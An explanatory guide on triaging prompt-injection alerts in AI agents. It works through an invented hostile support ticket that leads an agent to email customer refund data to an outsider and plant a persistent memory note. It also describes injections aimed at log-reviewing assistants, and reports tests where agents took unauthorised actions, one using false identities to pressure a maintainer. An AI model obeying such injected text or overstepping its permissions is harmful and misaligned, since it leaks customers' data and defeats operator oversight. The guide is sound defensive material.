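# Responding to prompt-injection alerts in deployed AI agents

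## How prompt injection reaches an agent and how a detector halts it

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It matters most in AI agents, which pair a language model with software that can take actions such as sending an email, looking up an order, or issuing a refund. Companies that run agents therefore place detectors between the model and the text it reads, and when a detector fires, the software stops the agent. Someone must then determine whether the stop was justified, where the text came from, and what the agent had already changed because of it.

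A prompt injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads while doing its job, such as a web page or a support ticket. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, makes a similar distinction and describes indirect injection as manipulation of external data that the model refers to. Indirect injection is more troublesome for a support agent because the user has done nothing wrong and often never sees the injected text.

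### Why hijacking works

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, the scaffolding carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. One request can take many rounds, and each round can bring in text that nobody at the company wrote.

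A language model takes its input as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), which includes the operator's instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions, tool results and anything from stored memory. The scaffolding puts markers between these parts, and developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above text in a tool result. But the ranking is a learned tendency, and it can fail. Language models lack the separation found in a well-written database query, where the database receives the command and a customer's name separately, so the name never runs as a command. A model computes each next token from the whole sequence, so an order in a support ticket can affect the output in the same way as an order from the operator. Attackers make this more likely by imitating system notices, claiming authority, or phrasing the instruction as though the user had asked for it.

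### One hostile ticket

An invented operator runs a customer-support agent for many companies, called tenants, which share one deployment. The operator screens 200,000 segments a day. A segment is a piece of text screened separately, such as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry. All figures about this operator are invented.

A stranger files a ticket about a late delivery with one tenant, a furniture seller. Below the complaint, the stranger adds a paragraph presented as a notice for automated assistants, with instructions to look up the customers who have open refunds, email the list to an outside address for an audit, and save a note that refunds to a certain account need no approval.

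The ticket sits in the furniture company's ticketing system with no effect until the next morning, when an employee asks the agent to summarise the open tickets and draft replies. The model produces a call to the ticket tool, the scaffolding runs it, and the full text of the ticket comes back as a tool result. The attacker's paragraph is now part of the model's context, the sequence from which it computes its next step.

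The model may summarise the complaint and may mention the strange paragraph to the employee. If the injection succeeds, the model calls the customer-lookup tool and then the email tool, with the list in the body of the message. The agent has permission to do both and does so routinely. Another call writes the refund note into the furniture company's namespace in the agent's memory. A memory namespace is a separately addressed part of the stored memory, for example one per customer or per project. The employee gets her summary and closes the window.

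A week later, a colleague of hers asks about a refund. The scaffolding loads the note from memory into a fresh context, where it looks like company policy. Nothing connects it to the stranger's ticket unless the operator kept its provenance, the record of where an entry came from and what it was derived from.

### Where the detector sits and what a halt does

A detector is a classifier, rule set or model that screens text or actions for signs of prompt injection. The operator could place one at several points in the attack described in the ticket.

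| Point of screening | What the detector screens in this case | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The employee's request for a summary | The request is harmless, and an indirect injection never passes this point |
| Tool result | The full text of the ticket | Attackers can reword the instruction or bury it in a long document |
| Proposed action | An email of customer records to an outside address | Earlier calls in the same run have already happened |
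| Memory write | A short note about refund approval | The note reads like ordinary business |
| Memory read | The same note, a week later | The ticket that produced it is out of sight |

Screening tool results catches the attack earliest, while screening proposed actions depends much less on the attacker's wording. For example, emailing refund records to a stranger is a poor fit for a request to summarise tickets, whatever text led to it. Operators who can accept the delay and expense have reason to do both. A detector that screens each segment separately can miss an instruction spread over two tickets, neither of which looks hostile alone.

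Many detectors produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold above which the verdict is "attack". If the threshold is 0.80 and the ticket scores 0.93, the detector fires. A rule set may report only whether a pattern matched, while some systems add a middle verdict that lets the text through but marks it for review. A score of 0.93 can be read as a 93 per cent chance of an attack only if somebody has calibrated the scores against the operator's own traffic.

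When the detector is a language model, it also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to use that text to manipulate it. The Coalition for Secure AI lists LLM-based classifiers among its detection mechanisms and calls for strong security controls on all of them. It also advises teams to calibrate against a baseline to avoid false positives, though its table for the detection phase gives no target rate.

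A halt stops an agent's run, or one step in it, because the detector fired. To stop one step, the scaffolding might replace the ticket with a short notice, so that the agent can still summarise the other tickets, or it might cancel the email call and let the rest of the run continue. Stopping the whole run is safer but more annoying for the employee, who gets an error message and probably tries again. The agent then fetches the same ticket, and the detector fires again.

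A halt cannot reverse earlier steps. If the model had written the refund note before trying to send the email, a detector on proposed actions would have stopped the email but left the note in memory. For that reason, when a halt or a group of halts needs attention, responders receive a record called an alert. The alert should lead them to the trace, the linked log of everything that happened in the run.

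### How often the detector is wrong

Three quantities describe a detector's errors. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless segments on which the detector fires, and recall is the share of attack segments on which it fires. Precision is the share of halts that are real attacks. It affects responders most, because it determines how much of their day they spend on false alarms.

Suppose that 20 of the invented operator's 200,000 daily segments are attacks, that the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent and recall is 90 per cent, and that each firing causes one halt. Then:

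- Of 199,980 harmless segments, the detector fires on about 200.
- Of 20 attack segments, it fires on 18 and misses 2.
- Precision is 18 ÷ (18 + 200), or about 8 per cent.

A vendor could truthfully call this detector 99.9 per cent accurate, and eleven halts in twelve would still be false. The cause is the rarity of attacks. If *a* is the share of segments that are attacks, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

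precision = *r* × *a* ÷ (*r* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)).

When *a* is one in ten thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as the detector. If attackers sent 200 hostile segments one day instead of 20, the same detector at the same threshold would produce 180 true halts and its usual 200 false ones, and precision would rise to 47 per cent.

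Raising the detector's threshold reduces false halts but lets more attacks through. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 0.02 per cent and recall to 70 per cent. The operator then gets about 40 false halts and 14 true ones a day, so precision rises to about 26 per cent, but six attacks a day get past the detector instead of two. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do. It may well be for an agent that only reads public help pages, but it looks reckless for one that issues refunds, unless a second detector screens the refunds.

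The false halts also disrupt the tenants' work. If the operator's agent makes 10,000 runs a day with 20 segments in each, 200 daily false halts interrupt roughly one run in fifty. Tenants notice, and some will ask the operator to turn the detector off.

### Three places a source can lie

Once an alert looks real, responders need to know where the flagged text entered. In a deployment like this one, it can come from a tool, a memory namespace or a tenant's input.

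Most outside text reaches an agent through its tools. The operator writes some of these tools and gets others from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Another company may run the server. Hostile text can arrive in a tool's results, as the ticket did, or in the tool's description, which the scaffolding places in the context so that the model can call the tool. A malicious server can therefore reach an agent that has never called it. If many tenants use the same server, all of them are exposed.

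A memory namespace is a separate source because its entries remain after the material that produced them is deleted. Even if the furniture company deletes the ticket, the refund note will still enter the context of every run that loads the namespace.

A tenant's input includes what its users type and upload and what its own customers send it. The attacker can therefore be someone outside the tenant, like the stranger with a complaint form in the example. An injection that arrives this way affects only that tenant, unlike one that arrives through a shared tool.

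These places overlap, which leads responders to make mistakes. The attacker's paragraph came from a tenant's ticket queue, reached the model as a tool result and left a memory entry behind. Disabling the ticket tool for everybody interrupts every tenant because of one ticket, while deleting only the ticket leaves the memory entry in place.

An operator with many tenants has one advantage over a company that runs an agent alone. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* that service providers in general can correlate events across their customers, may spot malicious activity sooner than any one customer, and can sometimes use an incident at one customer to prevent one at another. They add that providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, so a compromised provider is itself a risk.

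### The incident-response cycle

That document, better known as SP 800-61r3, is the general incident-response guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and much of the newer writing on AI incidents builds on it. Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, and it often takes further analysis to tell whether an adverse cybersecurity event points to an incident. Under the definition they take from US law, an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate security or acceptable-use policies.

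Under these definitions, a halt is an event, and a false alarm never becomes an incident. A real attack that the detector stopped in time is harder to classify. Because the definition of an incident covers imminent threats, the hostile ticket can count as one even if no email went out. An operator with 18 true halts a day will want a policy on which ones to investigate fully.

The previous edition of the guidance, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams should often share lessons as soon as they learn them. The 2025 edition therefore centres the response on three functions: Detect, Respond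 and Recover. Govern, Identify and Protect support these through the ongoing work of setting policy, knowing what systems one runs and safeguarding them. Continuous improvement connects the two levels and takes lessons from both.

For the support agent, Detect means deciding whether an attack caused the halts and finding the source. Respond means cutting off that source, and Recover means repairing the agent's memory and giving it its tools back. Improvement includes adding the ticket to the examples the operator uses to train and test the detector. The 2025 edition gives little detail on these steps, on the grounds that response procedures change too often and differ too much between technologies to fit in one static publication.

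### What agents change

A hijacked agent acts with valid credentials. In the ticket example, the agent used its own account to read records and send an email, both of which it was allowed to do, so nobody had to steal a password or break into a server. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* points out that an agent can stay within normal system parameters while going beyond its task, and that standard monitoring rules look for volume, speed and known attack patterns. It recommends feeding records of the agent's tool calls into the monitoring systems that analysts already use, because nobody will watch a separate console for agents.

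Credentials also complicate containment. When malware infects a laptop, responders can disconnect the laptop from the network, but an agent may reach a dozen connected services through its accounts and tokens. ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 doubted that isolating a single host would be enough. They pointed to revoking credentials and limiting the agent's authority.

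An agent may respond differently to the same attack. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a model will generally not produce exactly the same output even from the same input and system prompt, and concludes that operators must preserve the raw output at the time. Suppose a responder feeds the hostile ticket to the agent again in a test environment, and the agent merely summarises it. This shows that the attack fails some of the time, but she needs the trace to find out whether it failed originally.

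Finally, restarting the agent does not clear its memory. A restart ends the hijacked run and discards its context, but the refund note sits in a separate store and comes back with the next run that loads it. For models with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history as separate containment steps, and for agents it adds disabling tools. It also tells responders to take forensic copies first. Otherwise, a reset would destroy the evidence along with the malicious note.

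### How far the guidance has come

The Coalition for Secure AI has gone furthest in adapting the general incident-response cycle to AI systems. Its framework is dated 27 October 2025 on the cover, but a line inside gives the approval date as 27 October 2026, apparently a misprint. The framework follows the phases of SP 800-61r3, explains what to log and how to contain different kinds of system, and offers sample playbooks, including one for prompt injection through several channels and one for injection into memory. It makes model providers responsible for the model's robustness and standard guardrails, and makes companies that build on the model responsible for controlling the context, filtering at the application level and detecting incidents. The invented operator is in the second group, so it cannot leave the hostile ticket to the model provider.

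The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA mainly address agents that take significant actions nobody instructed, chiefly during training and evaluation. A footnote classes actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instructions, and so excludes them as the primary cause of what the agencies call a control incident. Some of the advice still applies to prompt injection, such as giving agents only the access they need and building ways to stop them quickly. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects to the exclusion and complains that the monitoring layers the agencies name leave out the identities, access grants and API tokens through which a deployed agent acts. He has a commercial interest in this area, but he is right that the support agent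 acts through them.

NIST, however, has classed prompt injection as an attack on AI systems. *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon's (2026) slides for the May workshop, lists it as an example of such attacks, which it separates from harm that arises through the misuse or malfunction of AI. A hijacked agent is both the target of an attack and a means of carrying it out. The slides' working definition of an attack on AI also covers damage to other systems that the AI system enables, so it probably extends to the furniture company's customer records.

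NIST published the results of that workshop in November 2026 as Internal Report 8621. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's notice announcing the report, says that the report gathers the views of more than 400 participants and names an update of SP 800-61 among the main areas for future work. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes the report's warning that life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If NIST keeps the division in the workshop slides, prompt injection belongs in Part A. MeriTalk also reports that the road map sets no deadlines.

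## First checks on an alert

In the first hour after an alert, responders save the evidence, find out whether the agent did anything before it stopped, look for earlier runs that the detector missed, and decide how serious the alert is. The hypothetical operator cannot do this by hand for every halt, because its detector fires about 218 times a day and an hour for each would fill 27 eight-hour shifts. Software must therefore save the evidence at every halt, and people should spend the full hour only on alerts that still look real after a quick reading.

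Suppose an alert arrives at 09:14. An employee of the furniture company asked the agent about a late delivery, and the agent fetched the stranger's ticket. The detector scored the ticket at 0.93, above its threshold of 0.80, and the scaffolding stopped the run. The operator, times and identifiers in this case are invented.

### What to save before changing anything

A responder who clears the agent's memory or updates a tool too early may never learn what the model read. The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, document every containment action, and maintain a chain of custody, meaning a record of who has held each copy. The only good reason to contain first is that money or customer data is still leaving, in which case the responder should cut off access at once, then write down when she did it and what evidence she lost. The 09:14 run has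 already stopped, so she can copy first.

She needs the full context as the model received it. A chat transcript is a poor substitute because it omits the operator's instructions and the loaded memory, and the scaffolding may have shortened older messages. She also needs the ticket as it arrived. If the scaffolding replaced it with a short notice, a log of the resulting context will contain only the notice.

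The raw output should include calls that the scaffolding refused to carry out, because a refused call can be the best sign of what the injected text was pushing the model to do. A National Law Review summary of the October 2026 federal practices lists rejected actions and tool calls among the evidence to preserve, along with tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did.

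Versions are easy to forget, so the sample record has a place for both the tool description and the detector version. The owner of an outside MCP server can change a tool's description overnight, and a detector vendor can ship an update at noon that scores the same ticket at 0.60. Without the old description and detector version, nobody can explain the morning's halt. The right-hand column of the record gives the nearest match among the twelve log attributes that the Coalition for Secure AI describes.

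| Field | Sample record (invented) | Nearest attribute in the Coalition's list |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | T-0914 | trace_id/session_id |
| Time and accounts | 09:14:07, the employee's login, the agent's service account | timestamp, identity |
| Model | Name and exact version | model_name/version |
| Full context | Saved copy, with a hash | prompt_text |
| Raw model output | One call to the ticket tool, no final answer | completion_text |
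| Tool calls and results | Ticket 4471, full text as it arrived | tool_calls |
| Tool definitions | Text and version of every description in the context | None |
| Memory entries read | Three, one of them written at 08:43 today | None (retrieved_docs comes close) |
| Memory entries written | None | None |
| Detector | Version 3.2, score 0.93, threshold 0.80, screening tool results | None (confidence_score concerns the model's own answer) |

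A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. If anyone alters the saved copy, its hash no longer matches.

The blanks in the right-hand column are less serious than they look, because the Coalition presents its attributes as a selection and covers prompt-injection detection, guardrail events and Model Context Protocol messages in a separate table of telemetry types. The Coalition also asks for system prompts and configuration to be versioned, which an operator could extend to tool descriptions. But an engineer who logged only the listed attributes couldn't tell which detector fired or which memory entries the model had read.

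OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording software traces. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to the model, token counts, messages and tool calls, so that records from different vendors fit together. Its weakness is different: recording message text, tool arguments and tool results is optional, because such text is often long and sensitive. An operator that keeps the defaults may have a complete tree of calls with timings but none of the ticket's text. Operators should turn on text capture in advance and add their own fields for the detector and the provenance of memory entries.

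US guidance on this is still unsettled. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's May workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection, and they asked for records of an agent's reasoning and execution. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* mentions a possible update to SP 800-92, NIST's log-management guidance, to cover telemetry, provenance and forensic evidence.

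### Whether the halt came in time

The responder's most important question is whether the detector stopped the agent before or after an action took effect. If it stopped the agent before, she has a blocked attack and a hostile ticket to deal with. Otherwise, she may have a data breach.

The 09:14 run looks easy to assess. The detector screened the tool result before the scaffolding passed it to the model, so the agent's only action was to fetch the ticket.

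A trace can mislead the responder about which actions took effect, because it records only what the scaffolding sent and received. A refund call that times out may have gone through, with only the confirmation lost. An email may sit in a queue for ten minutes, which leaves time to stop it. Some scaffolding makes several calls at once, so halting one doesn't stop the others. The responder should also check the mail server, the refund ledger and the memory store. The Coalition likewise recommends checking the logs of connected components, such as web servers and databases. To put the events in order, she should rely on which call led to which rather than on timestamps, since the clocks on two machines can differ by more than the time between two calls.

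Reading data is also an action. The customer list may have stayed in the context, or the model may have put it into an answer or a web address. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a demonstration in which instructions hidden in a documentation page led a coding assistant to send code snippets and cloud-key data to an outside address. The assistant's default settings allowed that destination, so a responder who checked only blocked traffic would have missed the transfer.

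Sometimes an injection produces no suspicious call. In March 2026 Microsoft published an investigation scenario in which a finance analyst receives a link to a genuine news site and asks an AI tool to summarise the article. The attacker has added an instruction after the # sign in the link, telling the model to present the article as highly negative. The tool places the whole link in the model's context, and the summary is slanted as a result. The tool sends no data out and runs no code, but the analyst may make a worse decision based on the summary.

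The scenario also shows why the exact context matters. Browsers don't send the part of a link after the # sign to the server, so the news site's logs would not contain the instruction. The page would look clean to anyone who visited it afterwards. Only the original link or a record of the model's input would reveal the attack. In Microsoft's story, the company had not approved the tool, so it might not have that record or the right to demand it.

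Microsoft's investigation has five steps. The security team finds out which AI tools staff use, monitors prompts and the use of sensitive data, restricts what the tools can reach, investigates, and then continues monitoring. The fourth step is the useful one for first checks. Investigators match the AI tool's activity with the outside links it received and the files it touched, consult the audit log of prompts and documents, and block access or change permissions where necessary. Microsoft pairs each step with its own products, but the method would work with other companies' logs. The stated outcomes, such as an attack contained without data loss, come from an illustration rather than a trial.

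### Runs the detector missed

Even if the 09:14 run was clean, the responder still knows very little about the attack. The same text may have reached the agent earlier and scored below the threshold. The detector misses two of every twenty attack segments in the invented operator's ordinary traffic, so the responder should assume that the agent may have been exposed before the first halt.

She first searches for exact matches. The hash of ticket 4471 matches every segment that contains only that ticket, but it misses segments where other text surrounds the ticket, because one extra character changes the hash. Next she searches for details that the attacker cannot easily vary, especially the outside email address and the refund account. She should search tool calls as well as texts, since an email to that address is evidence even if the attacker reworded the paragraph that caused it.

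For partial copies, she can break the attacker's paragraph into overlapping sequences of five words and count how many appear in each stored segment. If *A* is the set of sequences in the paragraph and *B* the set in a segment, the useful measure is

containment = |*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A*|,

the share of the paragraph's sequences that the segment contains. A more familiar measure, Jaccard similarity, divides by all the sequences in either text, and it works badly here. Take a paragraph of 60 words inside a tool result of 2,000 words, with no sequence repeated. The paragraph has 56 sequences and the tool result 1,996. Jaccard similarity is 56 ÷ 1,996, or about 3 per cent, which looks like no match, while containment is 100 per cent. If the attacker changes one word in the middle of the paragraph, at most five sequences disappear, and containment is still 91 per cent.

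Thorough rewording defeats this check as well. Software that compares texts by meaning can find some reworded copies but produces more false matches. The responder can also reread segments that scored just below the threshold and contain similar claims of authority.

At the invented operator, the search finds a run from 08:41 in which another employee asked for a summary of the open tickets. The ticket tool returned twelve of them as one 2,000-word segment. The hostile paragraph made up 3 per cent of the text, and the segment scored 0.62, so the detector raised no alert. The agent then emailed the refund list to the stranger's address and, at 08:43, saved the refund note, which is one of the three memory entries in the 09:14 record.

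The real incident happened 33 minutes earlier, in a run that did not trigger an alert. A responder who closed the later alert as a successful block would have missed the incident.

The search should cover every tenant, because someone who sends text through one company's complaint form can send it through many others. In this case the search finds no copies elsewhere, but it can only check text that is still in the logs. If the operator keeps full text for 30 days, the search covers about six million segments and would miss an attack from the month before. Whether a cluster of such matches is a campaign is partly a statistical question, and tracing the text back to its entry point takes further work.

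### How serious it is

The Coalition tells teams to rank incidents by severity, spread of damage, exposure to regulators and effect on customers. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to set up their own severity scoring, and they list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Neither the Coalition nor the agencies provide a scale, so an operator has to write its own. The following one would suit a support agent.

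| Grade | Action taken | Data reached | Persistence | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None before the halt | None | Only the original text, at its source | One, one user |
| Moderate | Records read, or a misleading answer given | Records entered the context but went no further | Hostile text copied into drafts or answers | One, several users |
| High | Message sent or record changed | Personal or confidential records left the tenant | Memory entry or file that later runs will load | More than one |
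| Critical | Money moved, data destroyed or access rights changed | Credentials, or one tenant's records shown to another | Text that spreads to other agents, mailboxes or shared stores | Every user of a shared tool |

The incident's overall grade is its highest grade in any column. Adding the grades together can rank incidents in the wrong order. If grades run from one to four, an attack that destroys one tenant's records but is low in every other column scores seven, while an incident that is moderate in every column scores eight, even though most people would want to deal with the destroyed records first.

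While a column is uncertain, the responder should enter the worst value she has not ruled out, and lower it once she rules that value out. The 09:14 run is low on its own, but the 08:41 run makes the incident high on three counts, because the agent sent a message, customer records left the tenant, and a note remains in memory. If somebody has already used that note to get a refund, the grade becomes critical.

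Persistence should have its own column because it determines whether the incident is over. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, warns in a report cited by Help Net Security that injections can persist across user sessions, reach other applications, and poison cloud storage and email inboxes. One of its examples is the Morris II worm, a proof of concept in which a malicious email enters the database that an AI email assistant consults. The assistant then writes new emails that carry both the malicious prompt and sensitive information, so the incident gets worse while responders discuss its grade.

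The number of exposed tenants can change just as quickly. In July 2025, an update to the Amazon Q extension for a popular code editor contained a prompt telling the AI agent to delete files, terminate servers and remove cloud data. AWS issued a patch two days later. The responder should therefore count every tenant exposed to a shared tool, not only those that have complained.

### An attacker's instruction or the agent's own doing

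A responder can grade by effect without knowing the cause, but must know the cause to apply the October practices. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it, so the definition excludes the results of prompt injection. If the stranger's paragraph caused the 08:41 email, the furniture company has had a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident.

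According to the agencies, an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. They accept that the two can overlap, for instance when an agent breaks into another company's system without anyone directing it to. They define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for training and evaluation, but the practices may also apply to companies that deploy highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

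Once somebody has established the cause, the distinction between an injection and an uninstructed action determines the response. An injection requires the operator to block a source and clean up what it left behind. Blocking sources achieves nothing after an uninstructed action, so the operator has to restrict or change the agent.

In the first hour, responders often cannot tell whether an injection caused an agent's behaviour or the agent overstepped without an attacker. An agent that emails customer records to a stranger leaves much the same trace whether or not a hidden paragraph told it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to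 press the maintainer to accept it. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure does not estimate how often a support agent would overstep. The piece argues that different causes may require different investigations, which is true, but investigators have to begin before they know the cause.

Missing evidence makes this harder. If she finds no hostile text, there may have been none, or the logs may not have captured it, as with the link containing the hidden instruction. If she does find hostile text, it may not have influenced the action. The model's written reasoning can help, but it doesn't reliably explain what produced the output. Some cases will also be mixed. Suppose the stranger's paragraph contains a request for a customer list, the lookup tool denies the request, and the agent gets the list by exploiting a badly configured account, which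 nobody told it to do.

The objection is right about the first hour, so it is best for the responder to record the cause as "undetermined" at that stage. Saving the evidence, stopping the agent and revoking its credentials make sense under either classification. A hasty label could be expensive later because, according to the National Law Review, the new definitions will probably affect contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation discovery.

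### When an AI assistant reads the logs

Many teams will give the trace to an AI assistant rather than read a 2,000-word tool result under time pressure. The Coalition recommends using AI to gather the data needed for triage and to summarise evidence. It also warns that AI forensic tools can become targets themselves and suggests running them in sandboxed, isolated environments.

In the invented case, the stranger could have added a sentence addressed to assistants that review logs, stating that the ticket belongs to an authorised security test and needs no action. A triage assistant that follows it will report a harmless test, and the responder will close the alert. If the assistant can also change tickets or detector settings, the attacker also controls a second agent, which probably has better access than the first.

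Isolation starts with taking away whatever the assistant does not need:

- It gets a copy of one trace, with no tools, no network access and no memory that survives the session. Hostile text from one tenant then cannot affect the analysis of another's.
- It fills in fixed fields, such as a list of tool calls and the location of each suspicious passage. Ordinary software checks that each passage really occurs in the trace.
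- Its output appears as plain text. A display that loads images or follows links could send data to an address the attacker chose.
- It may raise the severity of an alert but never lower it or close the alert.

The last rule matters most because the others don't protect the assistant's judgement from injection. An assistant with no tools can still be tricked into returning "harmless" in a fixed field. If it can only raise the level of concern, a successful injection means the team loses the assistant's help and perhaps some time, but the alert stays open.

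A short program, rather than a language model, should check whether the halt came in time. It can list the calls that finished before the halt, and it does not follow instructions written in a ticket. For the other questions, the October practices, as summarised by the National Law Review, offer two safeguards. Organisations should treat a monitored model's output as possibly containing exploits aimed at the monitor, and they should verify key facts with humans and cross-check them with models from outside the original model's family. A model from another family may not be misled by the same wording, but both models read the same hostile text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

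### Privacy limits on the evidence

The logs used for these checks are also a privacy risk. They contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which the operator's engineers may have no other reason to see, and logging full contexts repeats these details across runs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what a purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. The possibility of an incident does not justify keeping everything forever.

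The Coalition asks for privacy controls on prompt logs and tells operators to set their retention aims when they design the system. The National Law Review adds that, before an incident, legal teams should reconcile evidence preservation with retention schedules, litigation holds and data-minimisation duties. As a workable compromise, the invented operator could encrypt the full text and delete it after 30 days, but keep the text of a halted run longer once a responder opens a case. It should restrict the logs to a few people and record each access.

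The responder should redact the copies she shares and leave the sealed original intact. Software that strips out email addresses would remove her best search term, the stranger's address, from the ticket.

### Who has to be told

Once the responder finds the 08:41 email, the operator probably must notify others. Under the GDPR, the furniture company is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use its customers' data, and the operator is its processor. A processor must inform the controller of a breach without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the affected customers if the risk to them is high. A stranger could use a list of names and open refunds for fraud, so the operator should call the furniture company that morning,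 before it understands everything that happened.

Other laws may also apply. The Coalition lists breach-notification laws in all 50 US states, separate US rules for health data, finance and critical infrastructure, and the EU's NIS2 and DORA, which cover critical infrastructure and financial institutions. It advises operators to involve legal counsel. The first hour is a good time to do this, because several of the reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. The responder should record when she learned each fact, because a regulator may ask both when the detector fired (say, 09:14) and when the team confirmed that customer data had left (09:50).

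Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An agent that answers questions about sofas is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would be. Some vendors' pages still say the duty starts in August 2026. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the main high-risk requirements, and Article 73 has little effect until a system counts as high-risk under the Act. But Article 73 is in a separate chapter from those requirements, so delaying them does not automatically delay it. A company with a high-risk agent should check the start date in the amended Article 113, which sets when each part of the Act applies.

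Contracts often require more than the law does. ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities. The October practices, as the National Law Review describes them, call for notifying every party whose systems the agent compromised, even if it was not the final target, and for sharing timelines and transcripts with that party's responders. An operator with many tenants must share those transcripts carefully. If the 08:41 trace passed through a shared tool, the furniture company should receive only its own part of the record.

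## Telling an attack from a rise in false alarms

A sudden rise in halts may mean that somebody is attacking the agent, or that the detector has started to fire more often on harmless text. The alerts look much the same in both cases, so responders need to know how many halts occur on a normal day, and how much that number varies, before they can judge an abnormal day.

### What a normal day looks like

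The invented operator has so far assumed that its detector's recall is 90 per cent. Suppose it tests the detector on attacks from its own ticket queues and finds that recall is 80 per cent. With 200,000 segments a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, as before, the detector fires on 16 of the 20 attack segments and about 200 harmless ones. That makes 216 halts a day instead of 218, and precision is 16 ÷ 216, or about 7 per cent.

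The earlier formula for precision comes from simple counting: *N* segments produce *raN* true halts and *f*(1 − *a*)*N* false ones. Dividing the true halts by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

true halts ÷ false halts = (*r* ÷ *f*) × (*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)).

Here the detector's ratio, *r* ÷ *f*, is 800, and the traffic's ratio, *a* ÷ (1 − *a*), is 1 ÷ 9,999. Their product is 0.08, or eight detected attacks for every hundred false alarms. Perfect recall would increase this product by only a quarter, while halving the false-positive rate would double it. For half of all halts to be real, attackers would have to send this operator about 250 hostile segments a day.

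Published test scores don't show this because test sets contain far too many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples. One of their own detectors scored a random attack above a random harmless session 88 per cent of the time, but they calculated that it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved its precision between 3.9 and 11.7 per cent. An operator's precision can therefore change threefold even when the detector and the number of attacks stay the same.

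Detectors that read text have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that its best detector's precision was 89 per cent when one prompt in ten was an attack, 43 per cent at one in a hundred and 7 per cent at one in a thousand. At the invented operator's rate of one in 10,000, it would be below 1 per cent. The detector also flagged 1.2 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts, which would mean roughly 2,500 false halts a day for this operator. The operator's invented false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is therefore rather optimistic.

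### Whether 340 halts is too many

Suppose the operator expects 216 halts one day but counts 340. The simplest model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √216, or about 14.7. Under this model, 340 is 8.4 standard deviations above the mean, and chance would almost never produce a count that high.

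Halts are not independent, though, because an employee who gets an error tries again, and ten colleagues may open the same flagged document. If every flagged text caused exactly four halts, the variance would be four times the mean. The operator can measure this effect by dividing the variance of the daily counts by their mean over, say, 60 ordinary days. If the ratio is four, the standard deviation is √(4 × 216), or 29.4. A count of 340 is then 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, still far too high to put down to chance.

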